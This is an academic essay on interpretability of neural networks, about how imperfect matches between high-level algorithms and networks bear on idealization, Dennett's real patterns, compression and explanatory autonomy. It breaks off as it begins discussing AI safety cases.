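Requiring a minimum level of IIA is like applying the probability rule to interventions. Sullivan suspects that even a probability of 0.8 is too low if the aim is to identify causes. Circuit tests come closer to elimination because researchers overwrite everything outside the circuit, but the result depends on the replacement values. Sullivan knew of no elimination test for LIME and similar methods, and judges that they often fail as idealizations. In one comparison, the best method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time. Other researchers produced explanations that hid the most important feature.

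Sullivan also asks whether a distortion suits the explanation's purpose. To save computation, a Dutch health institute's model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen spreads only 5 kilometres from roads but much further from farms. The model therefore overestimated farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers had to drop the assumption. Similarly, a bank might advise a rejected applicant to pay off some debt even though the applicant's race had the largest effect on the decision. This could be acceptable as advice, but it would be deceptive as an explanation of the decision.

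The audience also matters, because loan applicants rarely know where an explanation is false, whereas physicists know where the ideal gas law is. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, points out that explanations can deceive people unintentionally because of technical limitations, readers' biases and organizations' priorities. Greater faithfulness doesn't solve every problem, since *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) warns that users may find a faithful explanation opaque or arbitrary.

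Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it aren't enough to show how the world works. In one of their examples, networks detected a respiratory infection in chest X-rays partly by using the markers for the left and right sides of the body. The explanations correctly showed this, but the markers predicted illness only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. So even an explanation that successfully idealizes a network is only about the network. By the same reasoning, explanations that match only a network's outputs, as LIME's do, can't show which steps the network takes.

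In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers set a limit on error, then choose the simplest explanation within it. The limit applies to every component that the explanation describes, so matching the final output isn't enough. Setting a limit beforehand is better than calling a model an idealization after it fails. But small errors in individual components can still produce a wrong answer. With a limit of 0.15 per neuron, we would have to accept the altered "and" network as a description of the original, although the two give different answers in 6 of the 32 tests.

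### When a high-level model idealizes

To show that a high-level model idealizes a network, researchers have to specify which behaviour they are explaining and identify what the model gets wrong, such as treating each neuron as if it responded to only one input. Testing whether the residual is causally active can help them find the error. If they can then remove or vary the misdescribed factor without changing the behaviour, the model meets Strevens's standard. Its explanation is good without that detail, which is what explanatory autonomy requires.

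If the behaviour changes, the model may still display a causal pattern of the kind Potochnik describes. Researchers would have to state the pattern and the range in which interventions confirm it. The explanation would then be autonomous for questions about the pattern, but explaining the exceptions would require the lower-level detail.

In both cases, the claim is stronger if a small change to the network would make the model exact and rival models would need larger changes. Researchers can measure this by training the network on the interventions it fails and recording how much its activations change.

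Calling a model an idealization is an excuse when researchers do so only after the model has failed and can't identify what it misdescribes. Sullivan warns against declaring success by inventing a new kind of idealization to suit a method. A model that scores 70% may well be an idealization, but calling it one after the fact, without identifying what it misdescribes, adds nothing to what the theorem already guarantees for X × Y + Z.

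## High-level models as patterns with noise

A high-level model may still correctly predict the effects of most interventions even when researchers can't identify what it misdescribes, which would be odd if it described nothing real. Similarly, we usually predict what people will do correctly by assuming that they act sensibly on their beliefs and desires, although nobody has found a list of beliefs in the brain. Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that beliefs are part of a real pattern in behaviour. A real pattern is a regularity that lets us describe data more briefly than by listing them, even if some of the data depart from it.

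### Dots, noise and compression

Dennett begins with six pictures, labelled A to F, each made of ten rows of 90 dots. The same program printed them all by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones. This produces five black squares, which he calls a bar code, but random noise changes some of the dots.

Sending a picture of 900 black or white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits. We could instead send "bar code, with the following exceptions" and then list the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some such description is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if no one has thought of that description.

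The saving depends on how we identify the exceptions. Giving the number of each wrong dot takes about 10 bits, so with 10% noise the 90 exceptions would cost almost as much as the whole picture. An efficient code uses short signals for common events and longer ones for rare events. An event with probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits, so each of the 90 wrong dots costs 3.32 bits, each of the 810 right ones costs 0.15, and the total is about 422. In general, if a share p of the dots are exceptions, the average cost per dot is the entropy of p:

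H(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

The noise levels below are Dennett's, and the other figures follow from the formula.

| Picture | Noise | Bits for the exceptions | Bits saved, before describing the bar code |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 422 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 730 | 170 |
| E | 33% | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 900 | 0 |

The same program printed picture F, but the noise has destroyed the pattern. In picture E, the bar code is worth mentioning only if we can describe it in fewer than 77 bits.

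### Choosing how much noise to tolerate

Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is played on a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two keeps its state, and every other cell will be off. This rule has no exceptions. People who watch the grid soon start talking about gliders, which are groups of five cells that travel diagonally, and eaters, which can destroy a glider in four steps. They predict that a glider will keep moving, assuming nothing gets in its way. This takes far less work than calculating every cell, but the prediction sometimes fails because stray debris breaks the glider.

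An arrangement of about ten trillion cells could contain a general-purpose computer that plays chess. Someone who knew this could predict what the cells will do by looking for a good chess move, but the prediction may be wrong if the program plays badly. Similarly, a neural network's arithmetic has no exceptions, but the algorithms we use to describe the network usually have some.

People may reasonably differ over how much error to accept. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses the simple bar code pattern and expects to lose about a third of his bets. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated pattern that is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance. Jones replies that his pattern takes less work, so he can place more bets and make just as much money. Dennett thinks that both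 patterns are real, and that the choice between them depends on how much work the calculations take and how dangerous the errors are. *Computational Mechanics*, which develops a mathematical theory of patterns, credits Dennett with being the first to give error-tolerant predictors a central role in an account of what patterns are.

### What a match of 70% or 90% saves

We can apply the same calculation to interventions. Suppose researchers run 10,000 interchange interventions on a network that answers yes or no, and each answer occurs half the time. A raw list of the answers costs 10,000 bits. With a high-level model, the cost is:

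total = length of the model + 10,000 × H(p)

Here p is the share of tests that the model gets wrong. If it gets 90% of the 10,000 tests right, the 1,000 misses take 3.32 bits each and the 9,000 successes take 0.152 bits each, for a total of about 4,690 bits. At 70%, the 3,000 misses take 1.74 bits each and the 7,000 successes take 0.515 bits each, for a total of about 8,813 bits.

| Match | Bits for the exceptions | Longest model that still saves anything |
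|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | 0 |
| 70% | 8,813 | 1,187 |
| 90% | 4,690 | 5,310 |
| 99% | 808 | 9,192 |

A match of 70% therefore shortens the list by less than 12%, even before counting the length of the model. That length should include the alignment map, because the algorithm predicts nothing about the network without it. Suppose the map is a single direction in one layer of GPT-2 small, which takes 768 numbers to specify. At 8 bits per number, the map takes 6,144 bits, more than even a 90% match saves on 10,000 tests. The map's length is fixed, but the saving grows with every test, so the 90% match would make up for the map's length after about 11,600 tests, and the 70% match after about 52,000.

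The misses take far fewer bits to record if they follow a rule. Suppose the model that matches 70% fails exactly when the last input is 1, 2 or 7. Each test has only two possible answers, so the model and this rule reproduce the whole list, and the exceptions take perhaps a few dozen bits instead of 8,813. Even a rough rule helps. If 2,800 of the 3,000 misses fall within an identifiable group of 4,000 tests, the exceptions take about 4,790 bits, nearly as few as for a match of 90% with scattered misses.

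The saving also depends on the number of possible answers. The addition task has 28, from 3 to 30, and a raw list of 10,000 answers to random tests takes about 43,600 bits. If a model matches 70% of them, marking the misses takes 8,813 bits and correcting them takes at most another 14,300, which still saves about 20,500 bits. A 70% match can therefore save a lot for addition and almost nothing for a yes-or-no question.

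If one answer is much more common than the other, even a higher score may be worthless. The small "and" network from earlier sections matches its algorithm in 26 of 32 tests, but it outputs True in only two of them. Identifying those two tests takes about 9 bits, while identifying the algorithm's six misses takes about 20, so "always False, with two exceptions" is the shorter description. All six misses are among the eight tests where the algorithm predicts True, which reduces the 20 bits to about 5. That is 4 bits fewer than the 9 needed for the two exceptions, but describing the algorithm itself takes more than 4 bits.

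### Does compression depend on the language?

Any description can be short in a language designed for it. For example, a researcher could invent a symbol that stands for an entire algorithm. Dennett considers a similar trick, in which the sender transmits only the letter "F" and the receiver knows which picture it names. He objects that the system has to work for every possible picture, and with 900 dots there are so many pictures that some names would be as long as the dot-by-dot list.

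The Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, report the view that the bias from the choice of language is negligible if the underlying machine is simple enough. A fixed difference matters little for large datasets, but a match of 70% on 10,000 yes-or-no tests saves at most 1,187 bits. A translator could easily be longer than that, so whether the match counts as a real pattern may depend on the language.

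The philosopher Tyler Millhouse thinks compressibility isn't enough to show that a system has a pattern, because people are too quick to find patterns. The Santa Fe Institute describes his example of a brain scan of a dead salmon, which produced a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. He proposes asking how hard it is to interpret a system as having the pattern. If a short program can do this faithfully, the system has the pattern to a high degree. For a neural network, that program is the alignment map. An eight-layer map that finds a perfect match in a random network is a long program, so the network realizes the pattern poorly despite the score.

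John Haugeland raised a different worry about interpretation in *Pattern and Being* (1993). Dennett treats patterns as things that an observer could recognize, but recognition means little unless the observer can be wrong. Haugeland argued that the standard of correctness comes from the larger pattern to which a thing belongs. A piece of wood counts as a rook, for example, because of its role in a game of chess. Similarly, a state of a network counts as "P = 9" because of its role in the whole sum, and we have identified it wrongly if pasting it into another run doesn't lead to the answer 9 + Z. If a search adjusts the map until these tests succeed, only tests that the search didn't use can show that the identification is wrong.

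### Patterns that compress without explaining

McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that compression can't distinguish real patterns from bogus ones. Any set of data is the sum of any pattern we like and a remainder. Oceanographers find several patterns in the same measurements of sea height, including a bulge at the equator due to the Earth's rotation and smaller variations due to tides and winds. Each comes with a different amount of noise. Suppose a pattern with a real cause gives the shortest description of some data. By changing the other causes at work, we could add so much noise that a bogus pattern gives a shorter description, even though the first pattern's cause is unchanged. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

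Researchers can easily do what this argument describes with neural networks, because they choose the tests. A wrong algorithm for addition can pass every test if the pairs of inputs are badly chosen. A saving in bits is therefore always relative to a set of tests. But McAllister's conclusion depends on requiring the criterion for a real pattern to be independent of anyone's interests. This requirement may be reasonable for a theory of what exists, but it is too strict for explanations, because an explanation answers somebody's question, and that question can give a reason to choose some tests over others.

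James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter criterion in 2007. They require a pattern to be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about unobserved cases. A list of exceptions isn't projectible. For the yes-or-no network with a 90% match, every further 10,000 tests would add 4,690 bits to the list, whereas a rule for the exceptions has to be stated only once. Ladyman and Ross also require that no other real pattern make the same predictions with less computation, which is meant to exclude redundant patterns.

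Suñé and Martínez show that this definition still lets in some redundant patterns. They replace it with one based on conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data when given something else as input. For a network, this means taking the rest of an explanation as given and measuring how much a further model would shorten the program. If two models predict the same answers on every test, adding the second doesn't shorten it at all.

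They also point out that scientists rarely look for the shortest description of everything. Biologists study stretches of DNA where a certain pair of bases is unusually common, though knowing where these stretches are isn't enough to reconstruct the genome. Similarly, P = X + Y can describe a real pattern in a network without being part of the best overall description of the network.

Ladyman adds in *Patterns All The Way Up* that the Game of Life is a misleading model of science. We can detect a glider only by looking at the grid, while temperature shows up in many independent kinds of measurement. The variable P would meet this higher standard if it passed interchange interventions and also helped predict the network's errors on unfamiliar inputs.

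### Rival patterns on the same data

Several algorithms can fit one network perfectly. Dennett thinks interpreters can disagree more deeply when the fit is imperfect, because they may not agree on which cases are noise. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who attribute mostly the same beliefs to Ella but sometimes bet differently on what she will do, even in matters of life and death. Each wins some of these bets, and there may be no pattern in the wins that would help either improve. In that case, he argues, both patterns are real and no further fact decides which beliefs Ella really has. He says the same of two people who interpret a machine as running different programs and therefore disagree about which of its outputs are errors.

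The calculation for yes-or-no answers makes this stalemate look less final. Suppose two models each match 90% of the 10,000 tests, and their misses are independent. They disagree on about 1,800 tests, and each is right on half of those. Each saves 5,310 bits before we count its length, so compression gives no reason to prefer either. But we can use both models in one description:

- They agree on about 8,200 tests and are both wrong on only 100 of them. Marking these shared misses costs about 780 bits.
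- On the other 1,800 tests, it takes one bit each to record which model is right.

The total is about 2,580 bits, compared with 4,690 for either model alone. If adding the second model takes fewer than about 2,100 bits, the pair is a better description than either alone. This suggests that each model captures something the other misses and that researchers should look for a model that covers both, but it doesn't show that one is better than the other.

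Researchers can also inspect the network's activations. Dennett accepts that someone who looked closely enough at the details could have predicted Ella's decision, but he regards this as abandoning the level at which Jones and Brown are competing. That reply is fair for people who only want to bet on behaviour, but it is less convincing for a high-level model of a network, because researchers who propose such a model with an alignment map are already making claims about the level below.

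### What interventions add

Dennett states his criterion for observed data, which can't separate the seven candidate algorithms for addition. Interventions can.

Interventions also help with the objection that a pattern may compress data without being causal. Dennett holds that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the kind he describes has found a causal power, which experiments can test by manipulating variables. In his example, a restaurant sign offers a free lunch, and changing what the sign means to passers-by affects the size of the crowd more than changing its typeface. But prediction isn't generally enough for causation, since a barometer predicts storms without causing them. A model that compresses the results of interventions on P describes what happens when somebody changes P, so its success is already evidence about causes.

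This matters for a dispute between Dennett and Jerry Fodor about where patterns come from. Fodor expected a clean process beneath the noise, like the program that printed the bar codes. Dennett replied that many small processes can together approximate an order that none of them follows. He made further pictures by scattering black dots around five evenly spaced lines, then repeatedly recolouring small groups of neighbouring dots to match the majority in each group. The results look like noisy bar codes, except that some edges are slightly out of place. He thinks it can be rational to ignore this difference and describe both kinds of picture as bar codes.

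Researchers who study networks often want to know which kind of process they are looking at. A single addition procedure and a large collection of heuristics may produce the same sums but can respond differently when somebody disables a few components. Geiger and colleagues give a reason to expect short algorithms in trained networks, because training seems to favour compression and sometimes to replace memorized answers with general methods. But this is only a tendency, and there is evidence that some language models add with many heuristics, so the expectation needs testing.

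Each high-level model has its own alignment map, which determines the activations that its intervention tests overwrite, so two models' scores may come from different experiments. The trivial model, which stores the whole sum in P, completely compresses the results of its own tests, but it makes no prediction about what happens when researchers overwrite only the activations that hold X + Y. A fair comparison would combine the results of both experiments and measure how much each model compresses them.

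### Three verdicts on Network A

A partial match can be read as a hedged law, an idealization or a real pattern, and these readings can conflict for the same network. They do for Network A, the addition network from the discussion of residuals. P = X + Y predicts the outcomes of 90% of interventions on it, and the failures are about equally common for every kind of sum.

The model does not qualify as a hedged law, because nobody can state the conditions under which it holds. Nobody has shown that it is an idealization either, since that would require identifying what it misdescribes. But it easily qualifies as a real pattern. For 10,000 random tests, it shortens the list of answers from about 43,600 bits to about 9,400, and the bits saved are more than enough to encode the algorithm and a simple alignment map.

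The third verdict seems right but incomplete. A wrong algorithm would pass only about 7% of these tests, so the match is not a coincidence, and it seems we have learned something about how Network A adds even though we can't describe the exceptions. But the saving in bits doesn't explain why any particular test failed, and it implies the same 90% chance of success for the next test whatever its inputs.

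The verdicts on the "and" network are nearly the reverse. By Strevens's standard, the algorithm is an acceptable idealization for explaining the False outputs, and we can use its own variables to state where it misses. But it describes the 32 tests worse than "always False" does.

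## Whether an imperfect match refutes autonomy

P = X + Y describes a real pattern in Network A, but a pattern can be real and still need help from the level below to explain anything. One argument for thinking that it does applies to nearly every high-level model of a network:

1. A high-level explanation is autonomous only if the low-level detail makes no difference to the outcome once we fix the high-level variables.
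2. When a high-level model doesn't match the network exactly, the low-level detail does make a difference.
3. High-level models almost never match exactly.
4. So high-level explanations of networks are almost never autonomous.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the results in earlier sections support the premise that exact matches are rare. But the premise about what a mismatch shows is false as stated, and the premise about what autonomy requires is stricter than most defenders of autonomy would accept.

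### What conditional irrelevance requires

The requirement in the first premise is conditional irrelevance. As Woodward defines it, low-level variables are irrelevant to an outcome, given the high-level variables, if:

- some intervention on the high-level variables changes the outcome,
- some intervention on the low-level variables changes it too, and
- with the high-level variables held at any fixed values, no further change to the low-level variables that is consistent with those values affects the outcome.

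The second condition sets aside details that never affect a network's answers, such as the colour of the computer's case. The network's activations do affect its answers, but the claim is that the high-level variables already capture everything about the activations that makes a difference.

Defenders of autonomy often point out that many low-level states can realize the same high-level value. Woodward notes that conditional irrelevance is a much stronger condition than this. In the addition task, 70 of the thousand possible sums have X + Y = 8, so up to 70 recorded states realize P = 8. Conditional irrelevance requires that we can swap any of these states for any other, in any base, and get the same answer.

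We can write this in the notation used earlier for IIA. L(b, s) is the network's output on base b when the variable V comes from source s, and κ translates outputs into the algorithm's terms. The requirement is:

κ(L(b, s)) = κ(L(b, s′)) whenever V(s) = V(s′)

An exact match requires κ(L(b, s)) = H(b, s), where H(b, s) is the algorithm's prediction. An exact match implies conditional irrelevance, because the prediction depends on the source only through V. The argument against autonomy relies on the converse, that irrelevance fails whenever the match fails.

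Some scientists build conditional irrelevance into their choice of variables. Beckers and colleagues describe a climate model that reduces detailed maps of wind and sea temperature in the Pacific to two simple variables, with El Niño as one of the temperature states. The model's designers required that setting the wind variable have a definite effect on the temperature variable, whichever detailed wind map produced the setting. The finished model met this requirement only approximately. The philosophical account in *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* was partly inspired by this way of constructing variables.

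### Wrong predictions that don't depend on the realizer

Suppose we run the addition network on the base (1, 1, 3) and paste in P = 8 from two sources, (2, 6, 5) and (4, 4, 5). The model predicts 8 + 3 = 11 both times.

If the network answers 12 with both sources, the model's rule is wrong, but which source supplied the 8 makes no difference. If the network answers 11 with one source and 12 with the other, the realizer matters, because P = 8 and Z = 3 do not determine the answer. Both results lower the IIA, but only the second counts against conditional irrelevance.

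An invented network shows how large the first kind of mismatch can be. Suppose it computes the following, rounded to the nearest whole number (with halves rounded up):

O = 1.1 × P − 0.1 × (X + Y) + Z

The activations that hold P have a tenth too much influence on the output, and a separate path, which the researchers don't overwrite, subtracts a tenth of the base's own X + Y. This path resembles the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found in language models. On an ordinary run, P equals X + Y, so the two errors cancel and every sum is right. In the test above, the result is 8.8 − 0.2 + 3 = 11.6, which rounds to 12 whatever source the 8 came from.

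The rule O = P + Z is correct for exactly 60% of the million pairs of base and source. Yet the realizer never matters, and the longer formula is correct for every pair using the same variables. The mismatch shows that the original explanation needs correcting, but we can state the correction without describing any neurons.

Similarly, the ideal gas law gives the wrong pressure for a highly compressed gas, even though the pressure doesn't depend on exactly where each molecule is. Johannes van der Waals improved the law in 1873 by adding two constants for each gas, and his equation still relates only pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas.

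Conditional irrelevance can fail even when the IIA is high. Suppose ten of the network's thousand recorded states make the answer too high by 1 when inserted into any base except their own, while the other 990 always give the correct answer. The IIA is 99%, but conditional irrelevance fails because these ten states have different effects from other states with the same value of P.

The score does set an upper limit on how often realizers disagree. Suppose we choose a base at random, then two random sources with the same value of P. The two answers can differ only if the model is wrong about at least one of them, so:

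share of pairs that disagree ≤ 2 × (1 − IIA)

When IIA is 99%, realizers disagree in at most 2% of such pairs, and when it is 90%, they disagree in at most 20%. A high IIA is therefore good evidence that realizers rarely matter. But a low IIA isn't evidence that they often matter, because it sets no minimum on the share of pairs in which they disagree. That share was zero in the network that scored 60%.

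To find out, researchers can compare the two answers with each other instead of with the model's prediction. This requires an alignment map but not a correct rule for the output. In Network A, anywhere from 0% to 20% of the pairs could disagree. The failures are about equally common for every kind of sum, but we can't infer from this whether they depend on the realizer.

### When a corrected model exists

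Beckers and colleagues prove a general result about when we can make a high-level model exact by changing only its rules, while keeping its variables and the alignment map. (Altering the network to fit the model is a different repair, and an easier one.) In simplified form, a corrected model exists if and only if two conditions hold:

- PC1: If two low-level interventions translate into the same high-level intervention, they have the same high-level result in the same context.
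- PC2: There is a causal order of the high-level variables such that, whenever two interventions give a variable different values, they differ in how they set that variable or an earlier one.

PC1 amounts to the third part of Woodward's definition, with every high-level variable counted as an outcome. Beckers and colleagues use the conditions to work out when an approximate abstraction splits into an exact abstraction and an approximation. They don't discuss autonomy, so the claim that a mismatch leaves the low-level detail irrelevant when PC1 holds is an inference rather than their own claim.

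Their proof also shows how to build the corrected model. We carry out every permitted intervention, which for P in the addition task means a million runs. For each variable, we then record the value it takes for each combination of values of the earlier variables. PC2 ensures that these records never conflict. If a combination never comes up, we can assign the variable any value.

The recipe produces a table, which may not reduce to a formula. Suppose Network A's failures don't depend on the realizer. With a thousand bases and 19 possible values of P, the corrected model might be the rule O = P + Z plus a list of nearly 2,000 exceptions. The low-level detail would be irrelevant given this model, but the list would hardly help anyone understand the exceptions. Conditional irrelevance therefore removes one reason for thinking that an explanation needs low-level detail, but it doesn't make the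 explanation good.

Sometimes no corrected model exists, even though realizers don't matter. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a low-level system has three parts in a chain, each either on or off. The first copies an outside signal, the second copies the first, and the third copies the second. The high-level model has two variables. Ends records the states of the first and third parts, and Middle records the state of the second. The permitted interventions can set both ends together, but never just one. When the outside signal is off, these are some of the results:

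| Intervention | Ends (first, third) | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Set Ends to (on, off) | (on, off) | on |
| Set Ends to (off, on) | (off, on) | off |
| Set Middle to off | (off, off) | off |
| Set Middle to on | (off, on) | on |

The first two rows show that Middle depends on Ends, and the last two show that Ends depends on Middle. This is a causal circle, as in the earlier example of the three switches, so no choice of rules will work.

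The alignment map in this example loses no information, since we can recover the state of all three parts from Ends and Middle. Each high-level state therefore has only one realizer, so PC1 can't fail. PC2 fails because Ends combines something that happens before Middle with something that happens after it. Researchers could make the same mistake with a language model by assigning activations from layers 4 and 8 to one variable and activations from layer 6 to another. Splitting the variable fixes the problem. In the three-part chain, this restores the original system and simplifies nothing, but in a large network it might add only one variable to a short model.

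PC1 can also fail because of a badly chosen variable. In an earlier example, researchers tested whether a location in GPT-2 held the answer to "(A and B) or C", when it held only C. The answer is True both when A and B are true and C is false, and when only C is true. If we paste the location's state from each case into a base where "A and B" is false, the network answers False with the first state and True with the second. The realizer therefore matters as long as we interpret the location as holding the answer. Once we interpret it as holding C, we no longer have evidence that the realizer matters.

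When two realizers disagree, these variables don't capture everything relevant, but other high-level variables might. Passing the test supports autonomy only if the alignment map was simple enough for a wrong model to fail, because an unrestricted map can make almost any algorithm match exactly, which guarantees PC1.

### How much irrelevance autonomy needs

The remaining case is a network where realizers matter at least occasionally. If autonomy requires complete conditional irrelevance, even one realizer that matters refutes it. But the best-known defence of autonomy assumed such exceptions would exist.

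Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, considers Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. People have exchanged money by handing over strings of beads, handing over banknotes and signing cheques, and these events have nothing interesting in common physically. Suppose a law of economics links one kind of event to another. Most of the physical events that realize the first kind lead, each by some physical law, to events that realize the second, but an unusual one may not. The economic law then has an exception, even if the physical laws have none.

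Fodor therefore expected lower-level sciences to explain the exceptions. In psychology, for example, there will always be lapses in behaviour that physiologists can explain but that don't interest psychologists. We could eliminate the exceptions by counting every physical realization of money as a separate kind, but then economics would have no general laws left. Similarly, if we gave each of the 70 states for P = 8 its own high-level value, the model would fit better, but it would no longer represent the network as adding X and Y.

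This shows that a science can keep its own categories despite exceptions. It doesn't fully answer the argument against explanatory autonomy, though. Fodor was mainly concerned with whether the categories of psychology correspond to those of physics, and an explanation can use its own categories and still need lower-level detail.

Woodward addresses the problem more directly by allowing conditional irrelevance to come in degrees. It may hold for almost all realizers, or for all realizers within a large range that includes the likely ones. For a gas, the exceptions have a total probability of zero. Woodward thinks this weaker condition justifies leaving out the detail, and that the justification depends on what the world is like as well as on human limitations. His *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* likewise treats invariance as a matter of degree.

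However, "almost all" needs a limit. Realizers that misbehave with probability zero are very different from realizers that misbehave 10% of the time, and Woodward gives no figure for how often they can misbehave before irrelevance is no longer good enough. People do seem to tolerate some loss of information. The commentary *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* points out that people simplify in ways that discard relevant information, which is hard to reconcile with Woodward's advice to preserve it. But that people accept such explanations doesn't show how much loss they should accept.

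A critic could also object that the exceptions affect our explanation of the successes. Suppose that in our base, 63 of the 70 states for P = 8 give the answer 11 and the other seven give 12. The critic would say that when the network answers 11, it does so because P is 8, Z is 3 and the state is one of the 63. The high-level explanation leaves out the last condition, so it is incomplete even when its prediction is right.

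That is true, but nearly every causal explanation leaves out conditions of this kind. We can explain a fire by a spark without mentioning oxygen, because there is usually enough oxygen for small differences not to matter. In the network, the choice of state is similarly unimportant only when the answer was 11. Replacing the state with a random one of the other 69 preserves the answer 90% of the time if it was 11, but changes it 91% of the time if it was 12. The value of P therefore explains an answer of 11 almost by itself, but an answer of 12 depends heavily on which state realized the 8.

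A partial match is evidence of the partial autonomy described in Robertson's *Autonomy generalised* if and only if the match's failures depend on the realizer. When they do, how far autonomy extends depends on which answers we want to explain and how often the unusual realizers occur.

### When more detail makes a better explanation

Even if the low-level detail rarely matters, someone might still prefer to include it. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that accounts like Woodward's have trouble explaining why we shouldn't. On these accounts, an explanation is better if it answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A low-level explanation mentions more of the factors that the outcome depends on, so it always seems to be better by this standard.

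Woodward hoped to avoid this result by requiring causes to be proportional, which roughly means they should include enough to produce the effect and no more. Franklin-Hall considers a car that crashes on a bend. One explanation contrasts its exact speed, 50 mph, with a safe speed of 20 mph. The other contrasts speeds above 30 mph with lower ones. The second seems better, but Franklin-Hall argues that Woodward's definition can't favour it, because in both cases changing the cause would have prevented the crash. If we also require the cause to cover every possibility, we end up preferring explanations so general they are almost empty.

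The trivial model of addition is an explanation of this kind. It explains almost nothing, yet it satisfies conditional irrelevance perfectly, because every state that holds a total of 15 leads to the answer 15.

Woodward accepts that the earlier definition of proportionality was inadequate and offers a new one. In response to the worry about empty explanations, Woodward discusses a pigeon that pecks when it sees a red target or when somebody tickles it. If we combined the two causes into a single variable, we couldn't represent the effect of blindfolding the pigeon, which stops it from responding to the target but not to the tickling. The reply also works against the trivial model, which can't represent a change to X + Y that leaves Z alone.

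Woodward claims only that high-level explanations are no worse than complete low-level ones when conditional irrelevance holds, because the extra detail doesn't help us answer any further questions about the outcome. Woodward also thinks we should compare only explanations that somebody can produce. Nobody can derive the behaviour of the stock market from particle physics, so economists don't have to show that their explanations are better than such a derivation.

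The second point offers less protection to high-level models of networks. Researchers have all of a network's weights and can calculate the effect of any intervention by running it. Woodward even allows that a derivation can count as produced when people can't follow it. A low-level explanation of a network's answer therefore competes with the high-level one, and the case for leaving out the low-level one depends mainly on conditional irrelevance. If realizers often matter, our limitations may explain why we want a simpler model without making that model sufficient.

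Philosophers who favor mechanistic explanation have reached a similar position. Critics accused them of holding that more detail always improves an explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Carl Craver denies this and accepts legitimate practical reasons for leaving details out. In 2020, Craver and David Kaplan argued that only relevant details improve an explanation. They define a complete mechanism for one outcome rather than another as one that includes all and only the factors relevant to that contrast, as quoted in Kohar's *mechanistic explanatory texts*.

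Which details are relevant therefore depends on the contrast. Suppose the network outputs 12 after we paste in P = 8 from the source (4, 4, 5), but would have output 11 if we had taken P = 8 from (2, 6, 5). To explain why the output was 12 rather than 11, we have to mention the particular state that realized the 8. To explain why the output rose above 10 instead of staying at 5, as on the ordinary run, we need only P = 8 and Z = 3, because both states have that effect. The same failed test can refute autonomy for one question but not for another.

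Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini argued in 2016 that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation leaves things out, because it must identify what produces a general phenomenon and not just a single case. "The network adds X and Y first" may be a good explanation of how the network usually gets its sums right, even if a complete account of one odd answer would have to list hundreds of activations. But researchers can't use this argument to dismiss a failure that is part of what they set out to explain. If they want to explain the network's answers after interventions on P, they also have to explain an answer of 12.

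We also don't have to choose a single level of explanation. Woodward thinks that facts about neurons probably matter to much of our psychology even once we fix the psychological variables, so the best explanations will combine neural and psychological facts. Todorović and Bregant (2025), in *Sacrificing Natural Kinds*, argue that cognitive science depends on combining levels for its success, and object that Fodor's kind of autonomy would prevent this. For a network with a few odd realizers, a mixed explanation might use O = P + Z for most answers and describe the activations that cause the exceptions. Such an explanation gives up complete autonomy but still relies mostly on P.

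If even approximate irrelevance fails, the high-level theory may not be worth keeping. Woodward borrows the term "model chaos" from the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who imagined a world in which engineers could not model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks. Woodward says the high-level theory is inadequate in such a case. A network would be in this condition if almost every set of high-level variables had realizers that often differed in their effects. One poor score for one algorithm is far from enough to show this, since the fault may lie in the algorithm's rule, its variables or the alignment map.

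What a mismatch does to autonomy therefore depends on its kind:

| Kind of mismatch | Example in an addition network | Effect on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | In a given base, P = 8 gives 12 instead of 11 whatever source it comes from | None. The rule needs correcting, but the existing variables are enough to correct it. |
| Confined to inputs that the model can describe | Predictions fail only when Z is 7 | None for other inputs. When Z is 7, it depends on whether different realizers give the same answer. |
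| Realizer-dependent but rare | One recorded state in 100 gives a wrong answer | Autonomy is nearly complete for the usual answers, but explaining the exceptions requires low-level detail. |
| Realizer-dependent and common | Half of the states for P = 8 give 11 and half give 12 | Autonomy fails for the exact answer with these variables. It may survive for a coarser question or with better variables. |

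## What a partly faithful explanation can support in AI safety assurance

If one recorded state in a hundred makes an addition network answer wrongly, P = X + Y still explains the network's usual answers. That may be enough for someone who wants to know how the network adds, but a company deciding whether to release an AI system can't ignore the exceptions as easily, because they may be the cases that cause harm.

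The company can present its reasons for releasing the system in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated use. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants and oil platforms for decades. The company would start with a broad claim, such as "this coding assistant won't cause serious harm when our own staff use it", then divide it into narrower claims and give evidence for each. Explanations of the network can supply some of this evidence, but a partly faithful one supports some kinds of claim much better than others.

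### Four kinds of claim

Suppose researchers find a direction in the coding assistant's activations that seems to represent whether a piece of code has a security hole. They might cite it in support of four claims:

1. The assistant represents whether code is insecure.
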